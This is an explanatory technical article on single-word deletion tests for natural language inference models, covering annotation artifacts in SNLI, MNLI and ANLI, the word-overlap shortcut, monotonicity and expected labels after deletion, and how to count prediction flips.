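# Single-word deletion in natural language inference: measuring robustness, detecting shortcuts and explaining predictions

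## Natural language inference, word deletion and shortcuts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A system assigns each pair one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is true, *contradiction* means that it is definitely false, and *neutral* means that it could be either. Older work calls the task recognizing textual entailment. Researchers have long used it to test language understanding, reasoning that a system could hardly label enough varied pairs correctly without understanding both sentences.

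Single-word deletion is one of the simplest checks on that reasoning. A tester removes one word from the premise or the hypothesis and runs the model again. The predicted label either changes (a flip) or stays the same. Neither result means much without some knowledge of where the test sentences came from, because the people who wrote them left many clues to the answer in the wording.

To show what the labels mean, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their writers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and one hypothesis per label:

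| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The premise gives neither the dogs' age nor their purpose. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The same dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. |

The contradiction depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences refer to the same boat. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by relating both sentences in each pair to the same photograph.

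### How crowd workers wrote the benchmarks

Their dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), holds about 570,000 pairs. The premises are captions from an existing photo collection. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each, one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. They were largely free to choose how to do this. These new captions are the hypotheses, and they average about eight words, against fourteen for the premises. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes, counting the original writer's, became the "gold" label. Individual votes matched the gold label 89% of the time. Agreement was lowest on neutral, which is a problem for deletion tests because removing information from a sentence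 tends to move a pair toward neutral.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used SNLI's collection method with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) has 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest. The premises are longer and more varied than SNLI's photo captions, but workers still wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so any habits that task encourages had the same chance to form.

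To build the Adversarial NLI (ANLI) dataset, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a short passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a model would get wrong. The writer saw the model's probabilities after every attempt. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked whether the writer's label was correct, and a third broke ties. The three rounds used progressively stronger models, and the test sets contain only pairs that the model got wrong and that passed the human check.

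In one of these pairs, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." This is a contradiction, but the model predicted entailment. The hypothesis doesn't contain "not" or any other word that reveals the label. A writer in this setting has little reason to use such a word, because a model that has learned the cue would classify the pair correctly and the writer would have to start over.

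### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models

Most of the older results on these benchmarks concern fine-tuned classifiers. A researcher takes a network such as BERT or RoBERTa, pretrained on a large body of unlabelled text, adds an output layer with one score per label, and trains the whole network further on labelled NLI pairs. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score.

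A prompted language model gets no such training. Its prompt contains the pair and an instruction to answer in one word. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compared both kinds of system on the same items. For the language models whose weights they could run themselves, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took whichever of the three answer words had the highest probability. For most of the models they accessed through a company's interface, they switched reasoning off and set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from the output. The two approaches now perform about equally well on intact MNLI pairs. A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B, given only an instruction, scored 88.9%.

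However, a fine-tuned classifier and a prompted model can reach the same score for different reasons. The classifier has trained on hundreds of thousands of examples written by the same people who wrote its test set, so it can learn their habits. The prompted model has not been fine-tuned on those examples, but its pre-training text may include the benchmark, and for most models nobody outside the company can check. Memorisation is therefore one possible explanation when a prompted model gives the same answer after a word is deleted.

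### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

A model can fail a deletion test in two opposite ways. One is to be *over-sensitive*, which means that its prediction changes although the correct label does not. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) pairs the premise "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" with the hypothesis "Tourists helped the lawyer", and the label is entailment. Deleting "angry" from the premise makes the two sentences identical, so entailment is, if anything, more obvious. A model that switches to neutral after this deletion is over-sensitive.

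McCoy and colleagues also cite an MNLI pair with the premise "This is not a contradiction" and the hypothesis "This is a contradiction." The pair is labeled contradiction. Deleting "not" makes the premise identical to the hypothesis, so the premise now entails it. A model that still predicts contradiction is *under-sensitive*, because its prediction stays the same after the information supporting it is removed. The term also applies to confidence. A predicted probability that stays just as high after the premise loses its key word is a symptom of under-sensitivity, even when the label is still defensible.

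Terminology varies between fields. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), a study of automatic essay scoring, uses "overstable" to mean much the same as "under-sensitive". One of its tests removed words from essays, starting with those that contributed least to the score. A BERT-based scorer stayed within 95% of its original performance with one word in four missing, even though the remaining text was no longer grammatical. As the paper's title indicates, the same system can be both overstable and oversensitive.

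### Annotation artifacts

A model can keep its answer after the evidence for it has been deleted. Much of the explanation comes from work in 2018, when two groups working in parallel trained classifiers that predicted the NLI label from the hypothesis alone. This should be impossible, because the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

To build such a *hypothesis-only classifier*, researchers remove the premises from the ordinary training set and train a text classifier on the hypotheses and their labels. They then test it on hypotheses whose premises have also been removed. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines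 in Natural Language Inference*, took an existing neural NLI model and removed the half that encodes the premise. If hypotheses carried no information about their labels, neither classifier could do better than the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label.

| Test data | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
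| MNLI, matched | about 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | about 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

On SNLI, a classifier with half the input missing answers two thirds of the examples correctly. Gururangan and colleagues named the patterns that make this possible *annotation artifacts*, meaning patterns that annotators introduced while writing the data. A model that exploits one is taking a *shortcut*, meaning that it follows a decision rule that works on the dataset because of a chance regularity, without solving the task.

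To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word *w* and label *l*, the share of the word's occurrences that came with that label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

With three balanced labels, an uninformative word scores about 0.33. In SNLI, "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction, "asleep" 0.91 and "sleeping" 0.88. For neutral, "tall" scored 0.93 and "because" 0.83. For entailment, "instrument" scored 0.90. Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent. They smoothed the counts heavily so that rare words would not dominate the list, and found similar associations.

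The annotators' task helps explain these words. Someone who needs a sentence that is certainly true generalises, so "dog" becomes "animal", "guitar" becomes "instrument" and an exact number becomes "some" or "at least". Someone who needs a sentence that might be true adds a detail the premise does not settle, such as an adjective like "sad" or "popular", a superlative, or a reason introduced by "because". The quick way to write a false sentence is to use "no", "nobody", "never" or "nothing", or to say that the person in the photo is sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. Mentions of cats also signal contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The instructions may have reinforced these habits. Their example about two dogs has "animals" and "outdoors" in the entailed hypothesis and a purpose clause, "to catch a stick", in the neutral one, and both patterns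 are common throughout the data.

Even the most informative words are fairly rare, and the classifiers reach their accuracy by combining many small cues, including sentence length. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

Gururangan and colleagues looked for evidence that models given both sentences also rely on artifacts in the hypothesis. They split the test sets into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This gap fits a reliance on artifacts but does not prove it, because pairs without a telltale word may be harder for other reasons, and the full models may not use the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier.

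The way hypotheses are written does seem to be a large part of why a classifier can predict labels without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and its relative gains over the majority baseline were by far the largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two in which people wrote hypotheses to fit assigned labels. Like SNLI, Multiple Premise Entailment uses photo captions, but its hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions, which people then labelled. The classifier did no better than the baseline on that dataset, although the comparison is not clean because it has about 10,000 pairs and SNLI has 550,000. The classifier did very well on another dataset, but many hypotheses there took the form "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label without a premise. That is background knowledge rather than a quirk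 of annotation, though the two cannot be distinguished from the score alone.

Nie and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI and tested it on the three ANLI rounds. It scored between 29% and 33%, no better than guessing, because the cues from SNLI and MNLI did not carry over. Adding ANLI's own training data raised the scores to between 43% and 50%, so ANLI has cues too, though weaker ones. Nie and colleagues attribute these cues to how people phrase things, such as tending to use more negation in contradictions.

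Deleting the examples that contain an artifact does not easily remove the shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it a new artifact that points away from contradiction. The problem is the distribution of the examples, each of which is valid on its own.

### The word-overlap shortcut

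Some shortcuts, such as word overlap, depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, so that "The doctor was paid by the actor" would be judged to entail "The doctor paid the actor." In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it. On test pairs built so that the rule fails, four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, later found that the effect is narrower than people had assumed and reverses when overlap is low. They measured overlap as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. At full overlap, BERT was right on 99.7% of entailed pairs and 13.3% of the others. The imbalance nearly vanished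 just below full overlap, and at low overlap BERT was right on 55.5% of entailed pairs and 96.7% of the others. This complicates deletion tests, because removing a word usually changes the overlap as well as the meaning, and a flipped prediction may be a response to either.

### Cues in later data

These findings are several years old and most of the models are obsolete, but the cues are still in the datasets. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated the hypothesis-only test with a larger RoBERTa and reached 71.6% on SNLI, about 60% on MNLI and 48.2% on ANLI. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a plain word-counting classifier and got 54.3% on MNLI, which is close to the 2018 figure, as expected for an unchanged dataset. On SNLI, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top hypothesis-only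 features for contradiction.

Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't help much either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's own evaluation items and 88% on items written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain the same patterns as the crowd workers' hypotheses, but more consistently.

When a model's answer stays the same after a word is deleted, the model may be robust, or it may be ignoring a word that matters. One SNLI premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country", with the hypothesis "The man is sleeping." All five annotators chose contradiction. Deleting "Asian" from the premise should not change a good model's answer, because the man is still inspecting something and so is still awake. Deleting "inspects" leaves no clear indication that he is awake,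 but a model that has learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction will probably give the same answer with the same confidence.

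## What should happen to the label when a word is removed

A flip is an error only if the correct label stayed the same, so a tester has to determine the correct label of the shortened pair before looking at the model's answer. That label depends on how the deletion changed the meaning. Deleting a modifier usually *weakens* a sentence, making it true in more situations. "A dog ran" is true whenever "A black dog ran" is true, and also when the only dog that ran was brown. In other sentences, the same deletion *strengthens* the claim, making it true in fewer situations.

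### Monotonicity and natural logic

Deleting a modifier usually weakens a claim, but under negation it makes the claim stronger. "No black dog ran" can be true if a brown dog ran, but "No dog ran" cannot. Deletion also strengthens a claim when the word is in the noun phrase after "every", which linguists call its restrictor. "Every dog ran" is stronger than "Every black dog ran" because it covers more dogs. In the rest of an "every" sentence, deletion has its usual effect, so removing "quickly" from "Every dog ran quickly" weakens it.

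Linguists call this property monotonicity. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) defines a context as upward monotone if replacing a term with a more general one preserves entailment, and as downward monotone if replacing it with a more specific one does. The quantifier "at least 4" is upward monotone, "at most 3" is downward monotone, and "at least 6 or at most 2" is neither. Deleting a modifier replaces a term with a more general one, as when "black dog" becomes "dog", so it weakens the sentence in an upward context and strengthens it in a downward one. In a context that is neither, such as "Exactly two black dogs ran", the original and shortened sentences don't entail each other.

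How often this matters depends on the dataset. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (Choi, 2026) used a rule-based program to find hypotheses containing an operator that is not upward monotone, and counted 551 among 9,986 SNLI development hypotheses (5.5%) and 3,329 among 10,000 from MNLI (33.3%). These counts are rough because the program agreed with a manual check on 87.5% of 200 hypotheses, and an operator in a sentence may not affect the deleted word. Still, the assumption that deleting a modifier always weakens the hypothesis will seldom be wrong on SNLI but could be wrong fairly often on MNLI.

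Natural logic turns these observations into a procedure. It works on the words of ordinary sentences instead of translating them into formal notation, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. The version used in *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) has seven relations between expressions, each of which maps to one of the three NLI labels. Equivalence ("mommy" and "mother") and forward entailment ("bird" and "animal") count as entailment. Negation ("human" and "nonhuman") and alternation ("bird" and "dog") count as contradiction. Reverse entailment, independence and a rare relation called cover count as neutral.

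To compare two sentences, a program edits one into the other step by step. For each edit, it looks up the relation between the old and new words, adjusts that relation for the monotonicity of the context, and combines the result with the previous steps. For example, to get from "All the kids run" to "All the boys sleep", it first replaces "kids" with "boys". "Boys" is more specific than "kids", and the position after "all" is downward monotone, so "All the kids run" entails "All the boys run". Replacing "run" with "sleep" then gives an alternation, and the two steps together make a contradiction. Deleting a word, as in changing "black dog" to "dog", is also an edit.

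### From the definitions to the labels

The expected labels follow from a strict reading of the three label definitions, like the one in *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022). Let *P* be the set of situations in which the premise is true and *H* the set in which the hypothesis is true, and assume that each sentence could be true. Then:

- Entailment: P ⊆ H (all of *P* lies inside *H*).
- Contradiction: P ∩ H = ∅ (the two do not overlap).
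- Neutral: *P* lies partly inside *H* and partly outside it.

Weakening a sentence enlarges the set of situations in which it is true, and strengthening it shrinks that set. Suppose a deletion weakens the premise, so that *P* grows. If the pair was neutral, it stays neutral, because *P* still contains situations both inside and outside *H*. If the pair was an entailment, the original situations are still inside *H*, but some of the new ones may fall outside, so the pair either remains an entailment or becomes neutral. If the pair was a contradiction, the original situations are still outside *H*, but some of the new ones may fall inside, so the pair either remains a contradiction or becomes neutral.

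The other rows follow from the same reasoning. For example, if *P* entails *H*, shrinking *H* may leave *P* covered, partly covered or not covered at all, so every label is possible.

| Effect of the deletion | Was entailment | Was neutral | Was contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise weakened | Entailment or neutral | Neutral | Contradiction or neutral |
| Hypothesis weakened | Entailment | Neutral or entailment | Any label |
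| Premise strengthened, still consistent | Entailment | Any label | Contradiction |
| Hypothesis strengthened | Any label | Neutral or contradiction | Contradiction |
| Sentence negation deleted from hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |

In the first four rows, only five of the twelve cells have a single possible label. A tester can score deletions automatically in those five, where any change from a correct answer is over-sensitivity. In the other seven, someone has to read the shortened pair to determine the label. Some training methods don't need the new label because they require only that the model's confidence not rise after a deletion.

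Splitting the hypothesis into small claims makes that reading easier. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) calls these claims atoms. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it entails every atom. If the pair is neutral, at least one atom is neutral and none is contradictory. If the pair is a contradiction, at least one atom contradicts the premise. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) applies much the same rules to spans of text.

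This is why a deletion can remove a contradictory detail without changing the label. Suppose the premise is that a black dog is running, and the hypothesis is that the same dog is white and asleep. Deleting "white" leaves "asleep", which still contradicts the premise. The rule for contradictions doesn't cover every case. If the premise is that either Ann or Bob won but not both, then "Ann and Bob won" contradicts it, although neither "Ann won" nor "Bob won" does alone.

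The last row of the table applies only when the negation covers the whole sentence, because deleting it then turns the hypothesis into its exact opposite. In an example from *Not another Negation Benchmark*, the negation covers only part of the sentence. The premise is that a woman did not promise to help a man. The hypothesis "She promised not to help him" is neutral, but deleting "not" gives "She promised to help him", which is a contradiction. According to the table, the label should have stayed neutral.

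Labels follow a looser pattern when the negation is removed from the premise. If the pair was a contradiction, the reversed premise is true whenever the hypothesis is true, so the new label is entailment or neutral. McCoy and colleagues' pair about "This is not a contradiction" becomes an entailment for this reason. An entailed pair becomes neutral or contradictory, provided the hypothesis could be false, and a neutral pair can take any label.

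### One pair, word by word

*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) reprints an SNLI pair labeled contradiction, with the premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses." The pair has fifteen words, so it allows fifteen single-word deletions.

| Sentence | Word deleted | Result | Reason |
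|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | An | Label preserved | Captions often lack an article. |
| Premise | older | Label preserved | The man still has glasses. |
| Premise | man | No readable sentence | "An older with glasses" has no noun. |
| Premise | with | No readable sentence | "Man glasses raises" does not parse. |
| Premise | glasses | No readable sentence | "With" has no object. |
| Premise | raises | No readable sentence | Nothing links the man to his eyebrows. |
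| Premise | his | Label preserved | The man still has glasses. |
| Premise | eyebrows | No readable sentence | It is unclear what he raises. |
| Premise | in | No readable sentence | "Eyebrows surprise" does not parse. |
| Premise | surprise | No readable sentence | The sentence breaks off after "in". |
| Hypothesis | The | Label preserved | The claim is the same. |
| Hypothesis | man | No readable sentence | "The has no glasses" has no subject. |
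| Hypothesis | has | No readable sentence | The verb is missing. |
| Hypothesis | no | Label changed to entailment | "The man has glasses" follows from the premise. |
| Hypothesis | glasses | No readable sentence | The sentence breaks off after "no". |

Four deletions preserve the label, one changes it, and ten leave no readable sentence. The count of ten is partly a matter of judgment. A lenient reader would still call several of those pairs contradictions, because "with glasses" remains in the premise. But if a model changes its prediction on one of them, the cause may be the broken grammar rather than the missing word. People's accuracy also falls sharply once a sentence has lost most of its words.

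Deleting "older" weakens the premise, so the table of expected labels allows a contradiction to stay a contradiction or become neutral. Here it should stay a contradiction, because age has nothing to do with glasses. Deleting only "glasses", the word that matters most in the premise, would leave a stray "with". A tester would have to delete "with glasses", which leaves a normal sentence and makes the pair neutral. Single-word deletion is therefore better suited to adjectives, adverbs and "no" than to nouns.

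SNLI is also about the easiest place to do this by hand, because each caption describes a single visible event. ANLI is harder. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) points out that ANLI hypotheses often depend on one detail of a passage, such as a date, a number or an embedded clause. A tester has to check whether the evidence appears elsewhere in the passage before deciding that a deletion removed it.

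### Where the rules fail

Some adjectives do not restrict the noun they modify. A fake gun is not a gun, so deleting "fake" from "The boy has a fake gun" produces an incompatible claim rather than a weaker one. If the hypothesis is "The boy has a gun", the label changes from contradiction to entailment, which would be impossible if the deletion had only weakened the premise. "Alleged" causes a milder problem, because an alleged thief may or may not be a thief. Zheng and Zhu warn that, because of such adjectives, their grammatical rules do not guarantee the right label.

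Choi also gives "only" and "many" as examples of words whose monotonicity is disputed. Deleting "red" from "Only Ann wore a red hat" seems to strengthen the sentence, because the shorter version means that nobody else wore a hat of any colour. But Ann's hat could then be blue, so the shorter sentence entails the original only if we already know that she wore a red one. "Many red cars were parked outside" is ambiguous. If it means a large number of red cars, deleting "red" weakens the sentence, but if it means a large share of the red cars, the shorter sentence doesn't follow.

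SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event can also affect whether the label should change. Take the premise "A black dog ran" and the hypothesis "A white dog ran." Without the convention, the pair is neutral because two dogs may have run. Deleting "black" weakens the premise, and the pair stays neutral. Under the convention there is only one dog, so the original pair is a contradiction and the deletion makes it neutral. Keeping the original label is therefore correct only without the convention. The table still works for SNLI if the tester treats "it's the same dog" as part of the premise and assigns the original label on that basis too.

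Annotators do not always apply the definitions consistently. Contradiction should be symmetric, since two sentences that cannot both be true conflict in either order. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites earlier work in which the annotators of SICK, another NLI dataset, labelled some pairs as contradictions in one direction only. When the paper tested language models on mathematical sentences, about a tenth of the contradictions the models labelled were also in one direction only.

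Neutral, the label on which annotators agree least, covers several different cases. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) points out that annotators may choose it because they see no good reason for either other label or because they see good reasons for both, and that they weren't asked which in any existing dataset. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) adds that neutral pairs include both unrelated sentences and hypotheses that are more specific than the premise. Deleting the extra detail from an over-specific hypothesis can produce an entailment, but deleting a word from an unrelated one probably won't.

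In the full development sets, Choi found no sign that downward monotone contexts are another source of disagreement among annotators. Annotators agreed very slightly more on hypotheses with downward monotone operators, but every difference was too small to meet the threshold Choi had set in advance. An earlier study had found less agreement on such hypotheses, but in data selected for disagreement. The boundary between neutral and the other labels is a harder problem for testers, so it is safer to ask several people to label the shortened pairs than to rely on the table alone.

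### Deletions in attacks and datasets

Zheng and Zhu's NatLogAttack applies these rules automatically. It starts with a pair that the target model classifies correctly and edits only the hypothesis. After a parser marks the monotonicity at each word, the program substitutes or inserts words, or deletes adjectives, adverbs and prepositional phrases, depending on the relation it needs. To keep an entailment, it can delete a modifier in an upward context but has to insert one in a downward context. A small language model filters out awkward sentences, and the program tries the remaining ones until the target model makes a mistake.

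Two of NatLogAttack's rules are looser than the strict definitions. The first strengthens the hypothesis to keep a neutral pair neutral, but this can produce a contradiction. For example, if the premise is "The woman has a black dog", the hypothesis "The woman does not have a white dog" is neutral. Deleting "white" strengthens it to "The woman does not have a dog", which contradicts the premise. The second rule strengthens the hypothesis to turn an entailment into a neutral pair, but the stronger hypothesis may still follow from the premise.

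Zheng and Zhu therefore asked at least three crowd workers to check each example, and counted an attack only if the model misclassified the example and most workers agreed with the intended label. On SNLI, attacks meant to preserve the label succeeded 35.7% of the time against BERT and 36.5% against RoBERTa, slightly above the 34.5% and 35.5% of the best competing methods. Attacks that changed entailment to neutral succeeded against RoBERTa 56.8% of the time and needed fewer than three attempts on average, compared with 45 for label-preserving attacks. In these successful attacks, RoBERTa still predicted entailment after the correct label had changed to neutral, an error called under-sensitivity. These rates combine deletions with insertions and substitutions, so they are only indirect evidence about deletion.

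An attack that ignores monotonicity can change the correct label, as in an example from Clare, one of the competing methods. The original premise was "The purple alien did not throw balls", and the hypothesis was "The purple alien did not throw tennis balls". Clare added "soccer" to the premise and deleted "tennis" from the hypothesis. Not throwing soccer balls doesn't entail throwing no balls, so a model that stopped predicting entailment would be right, but an automatic count of flips would record an error.

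Models trained on the usual benchmarks seem to treat most contexts as upward monotone. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) tested pairs that differ by one term, such as "I do not have any sugar" and "I do not have any brown sugar". When they replaced the shared context so that the correct label changed, a large RoBERTa trained on MNLI changed its answer no more often than when the label stayed the same. It did better when they replaced the terms, changing its answer in 61.3% of cases where it should have and 34.3% where it should not. Further training on HELP, a set of monotonicity problems, improved these figures to 75.4% and 27.6% and made the model much more responsive to context. But its accuracy on MNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, fell from 94.1% to 66.8%.

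For *CONJNLI*, Saha, Nie and Bansal (2020) took Wikipedia sentences with parts joined by "and", "or", "but" or "nor", used a parser to find those parts, and removed, added or replaced one. The original and edited sentences became the two halves of an NLI pair. When the hypothesis is the sentence with a part removed, the label shows whether the deletion weakened the sentence. Two experts labelled the pairs, and the final 1,623 are those on which both agreed.

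"He is a Worcester resident and a member of the Democratic Party" entails each of its halves. Removing a part joined by "or" normally strengthens the sentence, so "in 1889 or 1890" does not entail "in 1890". Negation reverses this, so if devices "did not produce gravity or anti-gravity", they did not produce gravity. Even with "and", the parts do not always follow. A record's total running time of "9 minutes and 9 seconds" contradicts a total of 9 minutes, because the two parts form one quantity.

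A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on this dataset, against about 87.5% on MNLI. On the development set, it scored 68% where the conjunctions behaved as in elementary logic and 58% where they did not. Saha and colleagues also changed "and" to "either ... or" in 100 pairs and adjusted the correct labels. The model's prediction stayed the same for every pair, probably because it relied on the word-overlap shortcut. The researchers then used simple rules to label automatically generated training pairs, but a manual check of 100 found only 70% correct. The errors came mostly from irregular conjunctions and incorrect parsing.

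Kaushik and colleagues asked people to make the edits instead of using rules. They sampled 2,500 SNLI pairs and had crowd workers revise the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, keeping the premise fixed. Other revisions changed the premise and kept the hypothesis. The researchers told workers to avoid unnecessary changes. Three more workers checked each result, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data, leaving 9,064 revised pairs.

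Some of the edits are pure deletions. In one hypothesis, a woman washes dishes in the river "while camping", a detail the premise did not mention. Removing those two words changed the label from neutral to entailment. In another example, the premise had a tennis ball "in her left pocket", and the hypothesis was about a ball in a girl's pocket. Removing the phrase from the premise changed the label from entailment to neutral. The table lists both changes as possible when a sentence is weakened. However, most edits also added or replaced words, so the results below measure sensitivity to small changes in general.

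| Training data for BERT | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

Revised premises are the harder test because the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same, so any cue in the hypothesis still points to the old label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on the revised premises. The second score is close to the 15.5% expected from the first. Each premise is revised twice, once for each of the other two labels, and the classifier has to repeat its original answer both times. It is therefore wrong on both revisions of the 69% of pairs it first got right, and right on one of the two revisions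 of the remaining 31%, which gives 15.5% overall.

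## How to measure sensitivity to single-word deletion

A deletion test is simple to run, but the result depends heavily on whether the tester counts individual deletions or sentence pairs. For one small NLI model, deleting a random word changes the answer about 5% of the time, yet 55% of the sentence pairs contain at least one word whose deletion changes it.

### Running the test

The tester first chooses whether to delete the word from the premise or the hypothesis. Deleting from the premise leaves every cue in the hypothesis intact, whereas deleting from the hypothesis changes the claim and may remove the cue. Removing a shared word from the premise lowers word overlap, and removing a word that occurs only in the hypothesis raises it. *MERGE* (2025) warns that heavily edited NLI benchmarks can lower a model's score by breaking a heuristic such as word overlap, a drop that is easy to mistake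 for a failure of reasoning. A single deletion is a much smaller edit but carries the same risk, so it is best to report results for premise and hypothesis deletions separately.

Language models split text into tokens, and a token may be a whole word or only part of one. If a model splits "snowboarding" into "snow" and "boarding", deleting the second token changes the word to "snow" instead of removing it. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes words from the reasoning that language models write out. It avoids this problem by first grouping tokens into words at spaces and punctuation marks.

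The tester also has to decide whether to delete punctuation as well as words. Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (*Reading Why*, 2026) ran deletion tests on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which annotators highlighted the words that justify each label. Their tests could also delete punctuation and the separator, the marker between the two sentences. When the token ranked most important for their main model was punctuation or the separator, deleting it changed the answer in 11–18% of cases, compared with 47–51% when it was a word. Including punctuation and the separator therefore lowers the measured sensitivity.

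One way to remove a word is to delete it outright, but this moves every later word one place to the left. Because transformers use word positions, the model's input changes slightly for each of those words too. Replacing the word with a placeholder, such as BERT's token for unknown words, keeps the positions but adds a token that rarely appears in real sentences. A language model can fill the gap with a plausible word, but it may put the deleted word back. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that BERT guessed the missing word correctly about 60% of the time on e-SNLI.

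Tongloy and colleagues deleted words in place, making the model ignore the deleted word while the others kept their positions. This requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be done with a model available only through a company's interface. It can also have side effects. Their main model scales its input by the number of words, so a deletion changes the scale slightly. When they applied that change without removing a word, some probabilities changed by up to 0.048.

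How a test removes words can reverse its conclusion. *ICE* (2026) tested whether the words that receive the most attention inside a language model matter more to its answer than random words do, using a score on which about 50% is no better than chance. On e-SNLI, Llama-3.2 scored 86.4% when the test deleted the words and 42.6% when it replaced them with retrieved text. Qwen scored almost the same with both methods (77.3% and 77.5%). A tester who uses only one method can't tell whether the result depends on that choice.

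Deleting a word can also make a sentence ungrammatical, as ten of the fifteen deletions from the pair about the man with glasses did. One remedy is to check the sentences by hand, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) did with three annotators. Because checking took about a minute per sample, the word-deletion test used only 200 samples. At that pace, checking every deletion from 100 pairs with 20 words each would take about 33 hours.

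The tester then runs the model once on the intact pair and once per deleted word. The median e-SNLI pair has 23 tokens, so 1,000 pairs need roughly 24,000 runs. For a prompted model, the tester should delete words only from the premise and hypothesis. In one experiment, *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) deletes tokens from the prompt instead, which measures how much the model depends on the wording of its instructions. Running some intact pairs twice also helps, because a hosted model may occasionally change its answer without any deletion.

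For each run, the tester records the predicted label and, if possible, the probabilities of all three labels. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could get probabilities from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not from Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7. Finally, the tester compares each predicted label with the expected label. The expected label comes from the table of expected labels if the table allows only one, and from human readers otherwise.

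### Counting flips

For pair *i*, which has *n*ᵢ words, let *f*ᵢⱼ be 1 if deleting word *j* changes the predicted label and 0 if it doesn't. Two measures follow:

- Flip rate per deletion = (sum of all *f*ᵢⱼ) / (sum of all *n*ᵢ)
- Share of pairs with a flip = (number of pairs in which at least one *f*ᵢⱼ is 1) / (number of pairs)

In an invented example, a tester has 100 pairs of 20 words each and deletes each word in turn. Of the 2,000 deletions, 160 flip the answer, so the flip rate per deletion is 160 / 2,000, or 8%. This is the chance that losing a random word, for example through a typing error, changes the answer. If those flips fall in 55 of the pairs, then 55% of pairs contain a decisive word, meaning one whose deletion is enough to change the answer.

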